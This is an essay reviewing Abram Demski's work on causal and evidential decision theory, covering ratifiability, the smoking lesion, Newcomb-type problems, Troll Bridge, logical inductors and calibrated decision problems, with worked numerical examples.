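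Demski's version gives a different answer because the do(a) in his formula cuts the link between a slip and the other prisoner's act, so confessing stays the only fixed point. His rule and Jeffrey's definition therefore coincide only on some readings of the definition. Demski relied on Brian Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* for a reading on which they do. According to Demski, Skyrms showed that ratifiability, reasonably interpreted, makes Jeffrey's theory select the acts that CDT would select after updating on which act the agent will choose.

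Sobel thought van Fraassen's case possible but contrived, since a stroke or a dose of truth serum is unlikely to affect both prisoners or neither. He offered the popcorn problem instead. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal message when, and only when, it has popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby only if the message influences him. Going is therefore strong evidence that there is popcorn. Going would be very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there is none. If he has decided to go, he is nearly sure that there is popcorn, so going is ratifiable. If he has decided to stay, learning that he was going after all would suggest that the message had influenced him, and going would again look better. Staying is therefore not ratifiable, even though he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn,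 and Sobel concluded that ratifiability gives the wrong answer.

With do(a) in the formula, an intervention that sends the man to the lobby would not be evidence of popcorn, so staying becomes a fixed point too. Sobel's objection to CEDT would then be that it fails to rule out going. Treutlein's variant has the same difficulty. In both cases, an act that is beneficial only in one hidden state is strong evidence of that state. Yet Treutlein thinks the agent should act on that evidence, and Sobel thinks he shouldn't.

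They may both be right, because the evidence for the robots comes from the payoffs and holds however a robot reached its decision, while the evidence in the cinema depends on the message. A man who goes because he has worked out that going is ratifiable would have gone without any message, so his going gives him no evidence about popcorn. Demski had made the same complaint about the classic smoking lesion. Sobel mentions that the belief could rest instead on a manager who reliably predicts his customers and stocks popcorn to match. It is then much less clear that the man should stay in his seat, because the manager could also have predicted his reasoning.

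Skyrms pictured an agent that reaches a fixed point gradually, starting out ignorant of its final choice and adjusting its beliefs as it leans one way or the other. (Demski noted that Skyrms also asked whether a bookmaker could exploit such an agent with a set of bets that guaranteed a loss.) Which fixed point the agent reaches depends on where it starts. In Treutlein's variant, a smoke-lover that initially thinks the hunter is as likely to come as not leans towards abstaining. The further it leans, the less likely the hunter seems to come, so it settles on abstaining.

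### Problems with no ratifiable act

In the second post, Demski overlooked the possibility that no act would pass his test. His example is matching pennies against a skilled predictor, where each player shows heads or tails and the predictor wins if the coins match. If the stake is 1 and the predictor is right 80% of the time, an agent that expects to show heads scores heads at −0.6 and tails at +0.6, so it wants to switch. If it expects to show tails, it wants to switch to heads. Egan's Psychopath Button has no fixed point either, since pressing and not pressing both have negative gains.

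Demski's solution was to let the agent choose probabilities for its acts and then pick one at random. The agent updates on the probabilities it has chosen, and every act it might pick must be among the best given that update. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that games have equilibria, guarantees that at least one choice of probabilities meets this condition. In matching pennies, each act gets a probability of one half. A predictor who can't foresee the random pick then wins half the time, and both acts are worth 0.

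This gives up part of the rule's appeal, which was that it was supposed to use all the information in the agent's choice. An agent that updates only on its probabilities ignores the evidence in the act it finally picks. In the Psychopath Button, both acts are worth 0 when the agent thinks it 10% likely that she is a psychopath. If she then randomly picks pressing, she has strong evidence that the button will kill her, but she has already finished deliberating. Egan thinks she should not press at all.

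To defend the change, Demski cited James Joyce's *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*, which distinguishes what CDT requires an agent to believe from what it requires the agent to do. On Demski's reading, Joyce holds that CDT was always meant to lead to equilibria of this kind and that anything else is not CDT. Demski suggested that deciding is really forming a belief about what one will do. The belief has to be in equilibrium, but the act can be anything consistent with it. He also argued, more practically, that a rule requiring agents to know their exact acts can't be satisfied in every problem. But mixing requires the agent's random device to control what it does, which Demski described in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018) as the hardest assumption of his later argument to accept.

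The third post's subtitle refers to what happens when an EDT agent gets the same self-knowledge. If the agent knows its policy in advance, except for the random choices it makes when exploring, its act gives it no new evidence about its preferences or its way of reasoning. It then defects against a copy of itself that uses different random numbers, and in Newcomb's problem it takes both boxes if the predictor can't foresee its random choices. This is a strong form of the tickle defence, in which the agent's knowledge of its own policy takes the place of the craving. Demski restated the point on 15 November in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, where the hidden parent is the output of an abstract algorithm that the agent shares with any simulations of it, and knowing the policy amounts to observing that output.

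CDT and EDT still differ if a predictor can foresee even an agent's random choices. In Death in Damascus, a traveller dies if he is in the city where Death expects to find him, and Death is never wrong. A CDT agent in equilibrium flees half the time, as if randomness could help, but an EDT agent doesn't. Demski proposed a constraint on causal models, the Law of Logical Causality, to make CDT's recommendations match EDT's in such cases. He later collected these posts in a sequence, *CDT=EDT?*, and wrote in its introduction that he had found reasons to reject every argument that had once seemed to him to favour CDT.

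### Fitting a theory to verdicts

Demski built CEDT by asking what rule would get all his examples right in a principled way. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, objects to this kind of procedure, quoting Demski's first post as an example. DiGiovanni imagines a friend who finds it intuitive to play an unfamiliar dice game and then adopts whatever probabilities make playing worthwhile. He argues that decision theorists do something similar when they start from a verdict such as "smoke" and look for a theory that gives it. Saying that someone should smoke means that she has decisive reasons to smoke, so a strong feeling that she should is not a further reason, and any justification has to come from the reasons themselves. He extends this objection to reflective equilibrium, the widely used method in which principles and verdicts about cases support each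 other.

DiGiovanni does use verdicts to help find reasons. His intuition favours smoking in the smoking lesion, and the reason he finds behind it is that choosing well isn't a matter of managing the news. But he also feels that he should cooperate with an exact copy of himself in a prisoner's dilemma, which looks like managing the news. He would decide between the two intuitions by examining the reasons behind them, and might end up accepting news management.

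CEDT can meet part of this objection. Demski argued for it, without depending on any example, on the ground that an agent should use what its choice reveals without supposing that the choice controls whatever it reveals. The objection is harder to answer when there are several fixed points. In Treutlein's variant, Demski called smoking the desired act, but his rule gives no reason to prefer it to abstaining. One could reply that smoke-lovers who smoke end up 10 better off. DiGiovanni would not accept this as decisive, because he thinks decision theories disagree about what doing better under uncertainty means.

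The best reply is that a strong intuition about a case may reflect good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni takes this seriously but thinks that such intuitions are weak evidence. People often find a simple reason for an intuition soon after noticing it, which gives them some feedback on intuitions of that kind, but they get very little feedback on intuitions whose reasons they still can't find after long reflection. He knows of no track record showing that these are reliable, though he says that a well-designed study could change his mind.

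Demski's posts fit this account fairly well. His intuition about Treutlein's example led him to the reason that CDT leaves available information unused, and others could examine that reason without relying on the example. Nobody in these posts found a comparable reason for choosing one fixed point over another.

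## Evidential agents that learn about their own behaviour

Demski gave CDT agents knowledge of their own choices so that they could use evidence that CDT normally discards. An EDT agent with the same knowledge has little evidence left to use. The EDT agent in his third post knows its policy in advance, except for its random exploration, so if it does something unusual, it learns only that it explored.

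### Copies and predictors

Suppose the two prisoners in Jeffrey's dilemma are exact copies except for the random bits that make them explore. An EDT agent that doesn't know its policy stays silent, because it expects its copy to do the same. (As before, a lone confessor goes free and the other prisoner serves ten years.) Now let the agent know that its policy is silence, with a 1% chance of confessing through exploration. The copy has the same policy, so it will be silent with probability 99% whatever the agent does this time:

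Silence: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09

Confessing: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−4) = −0.04

The agent would rather confess, so a policy of silence is unstable. If its known policy is to confess, silence scores −9.91 and confessing scores −3.96, so the agent has no reason to change.

Newcomb's problem works the same way if the predictor knows the agent's policy but can't foresee its exploration. Suppose the closed box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the visible sum is $1,000. An agent whose policy is to leave the visible sum gets $1,000,000 when it follows the policy and $1,001,000 on the rare occasions when it explores by taking both. An agent whose policy is to take both gets $1,000, or nothing when it explores. Taking both looks better under either policy, so an EDT agent settles on it and usually gets $1,000.

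This predictor is still right about 99% of the time. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco quotes Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to Newcomb's problem, that nearly everyone takes both boxes, so a predictor who always expects this will nearly always be right. She rules out that kind of accuracy by requiring the predictor to be reliable given each act the player might perform. A predictor that can't foresee exploration fails this requirement because it is wrong whenever the agent departs from its policy.

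If the predictor does foresee the random bits, each act is again strong evidence about the box. The EDT agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and leaves the visible $1,000, while a CDT agent still takes both. Demski wrote in his introduction to *CDT=EDT?* that EDT didn't always do what people claimed in such problems. Schwarz reports in *A dutch book against CDT?* that some philosophers go further and hold that a deliberating agent should always treat its acts as evidentially independent of the past, in which case even EDT takes both boxes. In Demski's argument, this independence depends on what the agent knows, and it fails when a predictor knows more than the agent.

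### The Law of Logical Causality

Under Demski's Law of Logical Causality, if learning of an event would change the probability an agent gives to its own act, the agent must treat that event as an effect of the act.

In Death in Damascus, a traveller who learned that Death was waiting in Aleppo would become certain of going to Aleppo himself. Under the Law, Death's location is therefore an effect of the traveller's choice, and a CDT agent no longer expects to gain by fleeing at random. This is a large departure from ordinary causation. In Gibbard and Harper's original version, as Fusco describes it, Death works from an appointment book written weeks earlier, and the traveller knows that he can't influence its contents. Demski later justified this departure by arguing that an agent that learns about causes by experiment could never find out that the book was fixed, because Death would be in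 whichever city the agent tried.

An agent that already knows its policy would not change its estimate of whether it will smoke if it learned that it had the lesion. The Law therefore leaves the lesion causally upstream of smoking, and both theories recommend smoking. For example, a smoke-lover robot that knows its policy is to smoke also knows that the hunter is coming, so it compares −90 for smoking with −100 for not smoking.

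Demski noted that this depends on how the lesion works. If it makes the agent's hand slip after the decision, learning about the lesion does change the probability of smoking, so the lesion counts as an effect under the Law. That seems wrong, since the lesion was there before the hand moved. Demski described the whole structure as far from watertight.

### The result for mixed strategies

*Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* turns the argument into a theorem. Demski gives both theories the same causal network. CDT uses its arrows, and EDT uses only the probabilities it implies. The agent chooses a probability for each act, never less than ε, and goes above ε only for acts with the highest expected utility. It knows which probabilities it has chosen, and nothing else influences the act. Write D for the chosen probabilities and H for any hidden causes of that choice. Then

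P(H | D, a) = P(H | D) = P(H | D, do(a))

Once the agent knows D, its act gives no further evidence about H, so CDT and EDT assign the same expected utilities and allow the same stable choices. The theorem does not determine which stable choice each agent will reach, so the two agents could still settle on different ones.

The agent's self-knowledge need not be perfect. If it knows each of its probabilities to within about 1%, its act can shift the odds of any hidden cause by at most about 2%, and the two theories' scores converge as the error shrinks. This version also assumes that the agent's choice varies smoothly with its beliefs. Demski concluded that introspective agents have essentially one way of working out what would happen if they acted differently. It leads them to defect against copies of themselves and to take both boxes when the predictor is imperfect, so he thought that better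 results in those problems would require something else, such as updateless reasoning or bargaining.

Demski later added a note saying that he had become much less optimistic. His framework could not represent XOR blackmail, in which a predictor sends a letter asking for money only if either the agent will pay or a disaster has happened, but not both. Intuitively, paying can't affect the disaster. But an agent that experimented with its responses to the letter would find that there had been a disaster every time it refused and never when it paid. Demski could not say where the intuition about causation came from or whether to trust it, but it clearly differed from what such an agent would learn.

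### Agents built from logical inductors

The theorem assumes self-knowledge, which an agent built around a logical inductor has to acquire. Logical induction, introduced in a 2016 paper, is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits by betting against them. A program's output is a mathematical fact, so the agent gradually learns to predict its own behaviour.

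In 2017, Demski compared two such agents. Both explore on some rounds, which the inductor can't predict much better than by assigning exploration a probability of ε. The evidential version scores an act by the utility it expects given that it takes the act. The causal version also conditions on the fact that it is exploring, which is meant to work like a randomised trial.

For Newcomb's problem, Demski used a predictor that runs the same inductor as the agent. If p is the inductor's probability that the agent will leave the visible sum, the payoff is 10p − 1 for leaving it and 10p for taking both. The agent comes to know p as well as the predictor does, so its act gives it no further evidence about the prediction, and leaving the visible sum lowers its payoff by 1. He proved that the evidential agent converges to taking both. If the predictor knows the act itself, leaving the visible sum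 is worth 9 and taking both is worth 0, so both agents leave it.

In XOR blackmail, the causal agent learns to pay, although people expect CDT to refuse. Suppose the disaster costs 2 and the payment costs 1. In the rounds when the letter arrives and the agent explores, it loses 1 if it pays and 2 if it refuses, so it learns that paying is better. Demski later found that the agent could also learn to refuse, if disasters are rare enough and it explores by taking any action it is too sure it won't take. But it would then refuse because it had become too confident that it would pay, which he called an absolutely terrible reason.

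Demski proved that the two agents behave alike when the payoff depends only on the act and no two acts tie. He only conjectured this for a wider class of problems, and he had to assume that the environment treats exploratory acts like any others, which is false in the Troll Bridge problem.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat had suggested that the consistency of an agent's logic might be a hidden cause of its decision. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (August 2019) presents Eisenstat's results as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10, and taking a poorer route through the stream is worth 0.

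In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It looks for proofs of what each act would pay and takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The argument against crossing goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent crosses, and that PA proves "crossing pays −10".
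2. Given its code, the agent crosses only if PA has also proved that crossing pays something better.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for an act that the agent really takes, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay −10.
5. So if PA proves "crossing pays −10", the claim is true, and PA can prove this conditional by going through the same steps.
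6. Löb's theorem states that whenever PA proves "if this claim is provable, it is true", PA proves the claim itself. PA therefore proves "crossing pays −10".

The agent finds this proof and takes the stream. Demski objected to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded, and to its reasoning as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He did not object to its avoiding the bridge, since such an agent can never prove that its own logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

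In a version with probabilities, the refusal to cross itself looks wrong. This agent maximises expected utility but follows a "chicken rule", under which it crosses if it ever assigns crossing a probability of zero. This lets the agent consider every act without dividing by zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. Another Löbian proof makes the agent certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it never weighs a small risk against a large benefit. It refuses to cross even if an explosion would reduce its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing would increase it by 10.

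Demski came to think of this as "the real smoking lesion". Inconsistency corresponds to the lesion and crossing to smoking, and the agent avoids crossing because it would reveal inconsistency. The agent doesn't need statistics about other people, because it derives the link between crossing and inconsistency from its own code.

Experience doesn't protect the agent either. Suppose the troll also punishes random exploration, which is another dumb reason to cross. An agent using logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each round, and then stop when it finds the proof. Demski had already mentioned in his 2017 comparison of the two inductor agents that a variant of Troll Bridge defeats them. A simple learner that does no logical reasoning can avoid this failure if it starts out optimistic enough to cross deliberately.

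One commenter thought the reasoning was sane. They argued that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can prove. Demski replied that an agent should work out what an action would lead to before deciding that only an insane agent would choose it. Otherwise, a chess player could reject a good move because it looked insane, when it looked insane only because she always rejected it. The commenter asked for a real example from chess, and Demski agreed that such cases are rare.

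The Law of Logical Causality makes this problem worse. A commenter on the third post had asked how the Law would classify the consistency of PA. Learning whether PA is consistent changes the probability that the agent crosses, so the Law makes consistency an effect of crossing. Demski agreed, and thought this was why the agent goes wrong. He suspected that the Law could not be justified for Troll Bridge.

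### When the theories have to agree

In 2020 Demski approached the question through betting. Suppose the football fan, who scores a mug at +9 under EDT and −5 under CDT, thinks it 10% likely that she will buy it. A bookmaker offers her a bet that pays an amount equal to her utility from the mug plus 5 if she buys it, and is void otherwise. Beforehand, the bet is worth 0.1 × (9 + 5) = 1.4 to her, so she pays 0.2 for it. While she is deciding, CDT values the mug at −5, which makes the bet worth nothing whether she buys the mug or not. She then sells the bet back for 0.1, for a certain loss of 0.1.

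The argument works only for acts that the agent thinks it might perform. If the fan is sure that she won't buy the mug, the bet is worthless to her, and her two scores for buying it can differ without losing her money. The less likely the act, the less the bookmaker can win. A commenter objected that if the 10% comes from forced exploration, selling the bet back does not show that the bookmaker has exploited her. She sells it as part of her preferred choice not to buy the mug, and in that case the bet is worthless anyway. It has value only if exploration makes her buy. Demski accepted that such an agent avoids exploitation, but answered that CDT still advises it to take the losing deal.

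He did not think this vindicated EDT, because he thought an agent could keep its causal scores equal to its evidential ones and still cross the troll's bridge, whereas an agent that relied directly on conditional probabilities could not.

### Calibrated decision problems

Demski's 2026 essay makes his original complaint about the smoking lesion more precise. A decision procedure takes an agent's beliefs and available acts and returns an act. Philosophers usually treat one set of beliefs and acts as a complete decision problem. Demski instead defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns an outcome, possibly with some randomness. The function can call the procedure more than once, as happens when a predictor simulates a player. With this definition, one can check whether the beliefs given to an agent match what happens when that agent is put into the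 problem.

Demski offers two ways to make the check. *Observation calibration* requires the agent's beliefs after an observation to equal the true probabilities given that observation. *Subjective-state calibration* requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate across all the occasions, including simulations, on which it is consulted in a given state of belief.

The two tests can give different results in Transparent Newcomb, where the player can see into both boxes. The predictor fills the large box only if the player would leave the small one after seeing that the large one is full. To find this out, the predictor may simulate a player who sees a full box that is really empty. The problem passes the observation test, but it fails the other unless the simulated player knows that the box may only appear full.

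The statistics in the classic smoking lesion problem cannot hold if everyone follows CDT. In the earlier example, half the population has the lesion, and the agent believes that 80% of smokers have it. But CDT agents all smoke, so only 50% of smokers would have the lesion. A CDT agent that knows this must either reject the statistics or deny that they apply to it. Demski thinks it is unfair to judge a decision theory by how an agent performs when the agent's beliefs are wrong in this way. He usually counts such a mismatch in the theory's favour, because an agent that follows the theory could never face the problem.

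One commenter had the opposite intuition. The lesion problem seemed fairly well defined to them, because with an imperfect correlation someone can feel a strong urge to smoke and resist it. They thought transparent Newcomb seemed broken, because a player who faces a perfect predictor and sees a full box can't consistently take both boxes. But the tickle defence relies on the smoker being able to feel the urge, so this reading keeps the lesion problem well defined at the expense of the conflict between CDT and EDT.

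It is less clear whether Demski's robots are calibrated. Their smoking rates come from their own decisions, so the statistics are accurate for the population. But his definition of a subjective state includes the agent's utilities as well as its probabilities. Every robot with a smoke-lover's utilities is on the hunter's list, yet each puts its chance of being on the list at one half. By that definition the robots are miscalibrated too, because of the lack of self-knowledge that Demski built into them.

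David Lewis would not have set the robots aside for this reason. He granted in 1981 that, if rationality includes self-knowledge, the tickle defence shows that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational. Demski finds this view natural for someone giving advice, but not for someone designing an agent, who wouldn't add flaws on purpose. He also argues that agents without introspection should still learn about their own behaviour over time, and that this is enough for the tickle defence.

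### How fast the robots could learn

Demski gave no estimate of how long this learning would take, and the following calculation is not his. Let the robots remember their past choices, and hold their smoking rates at 1.5% for smoke-lovers and 1% for the others. Each time a robot smokes, the odds that it is a smoke-lover are 1.5 times higher than before. Each time it abstains, they fall by about half a percent. For a smoke-lover, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

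0.015 × ln(0.015 / 0.010) + 0.985 × ln(0.985 / 0.990) ≈ 0.0011

per choice. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of about 3, so a smoke-lover that starts at even odds needs roughly 2,700 remembered choices on average. At one choice a day, that is more than seven years. Luck also matters a great deal. A typical smoke-lover smokes about 41 times in 2,700 choices, and one that smoked only 35 times would put the odds at about 2 to 1.

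The rates would shift as the robots learned. Robots with the same memories form a group with its own share of smoke-lovers, and the formula for the original population applies to each group. Smoke-lovers smoke 2.25% of the time in a group where they make up 80% of the robots, and about 53% of the time in one where they make up 95%. Evidence therefore builds up faster as a robot becomes surer of its type, and a smoke-lover that is certain of its type always smokes, as CDT recommends.

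So Demski's claim eventually holds for these robots, but EDT itself slows their learning. Smoke-lovers that avoid smoking because it is bad news behave almost exactly like non-smoke-lovers, so their records contain little evidence of which type they are. A CDT smoke-lover that explores 1% of the time smokes the other 99%, and remembering one cigarette would put its odds of being a smoke-lover at 99 to 1.

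In Treutlein's variant, the robots may never learn which type they are. If both types abstain except when exploring, both smoke 1% of the time, so a robot cannot infer its type, however much of its behaviour it remembers. CDT and EDT then agree, as Demski's argument requires, but both recommend abstaining, so every smoke-lover misses a gain of 10.
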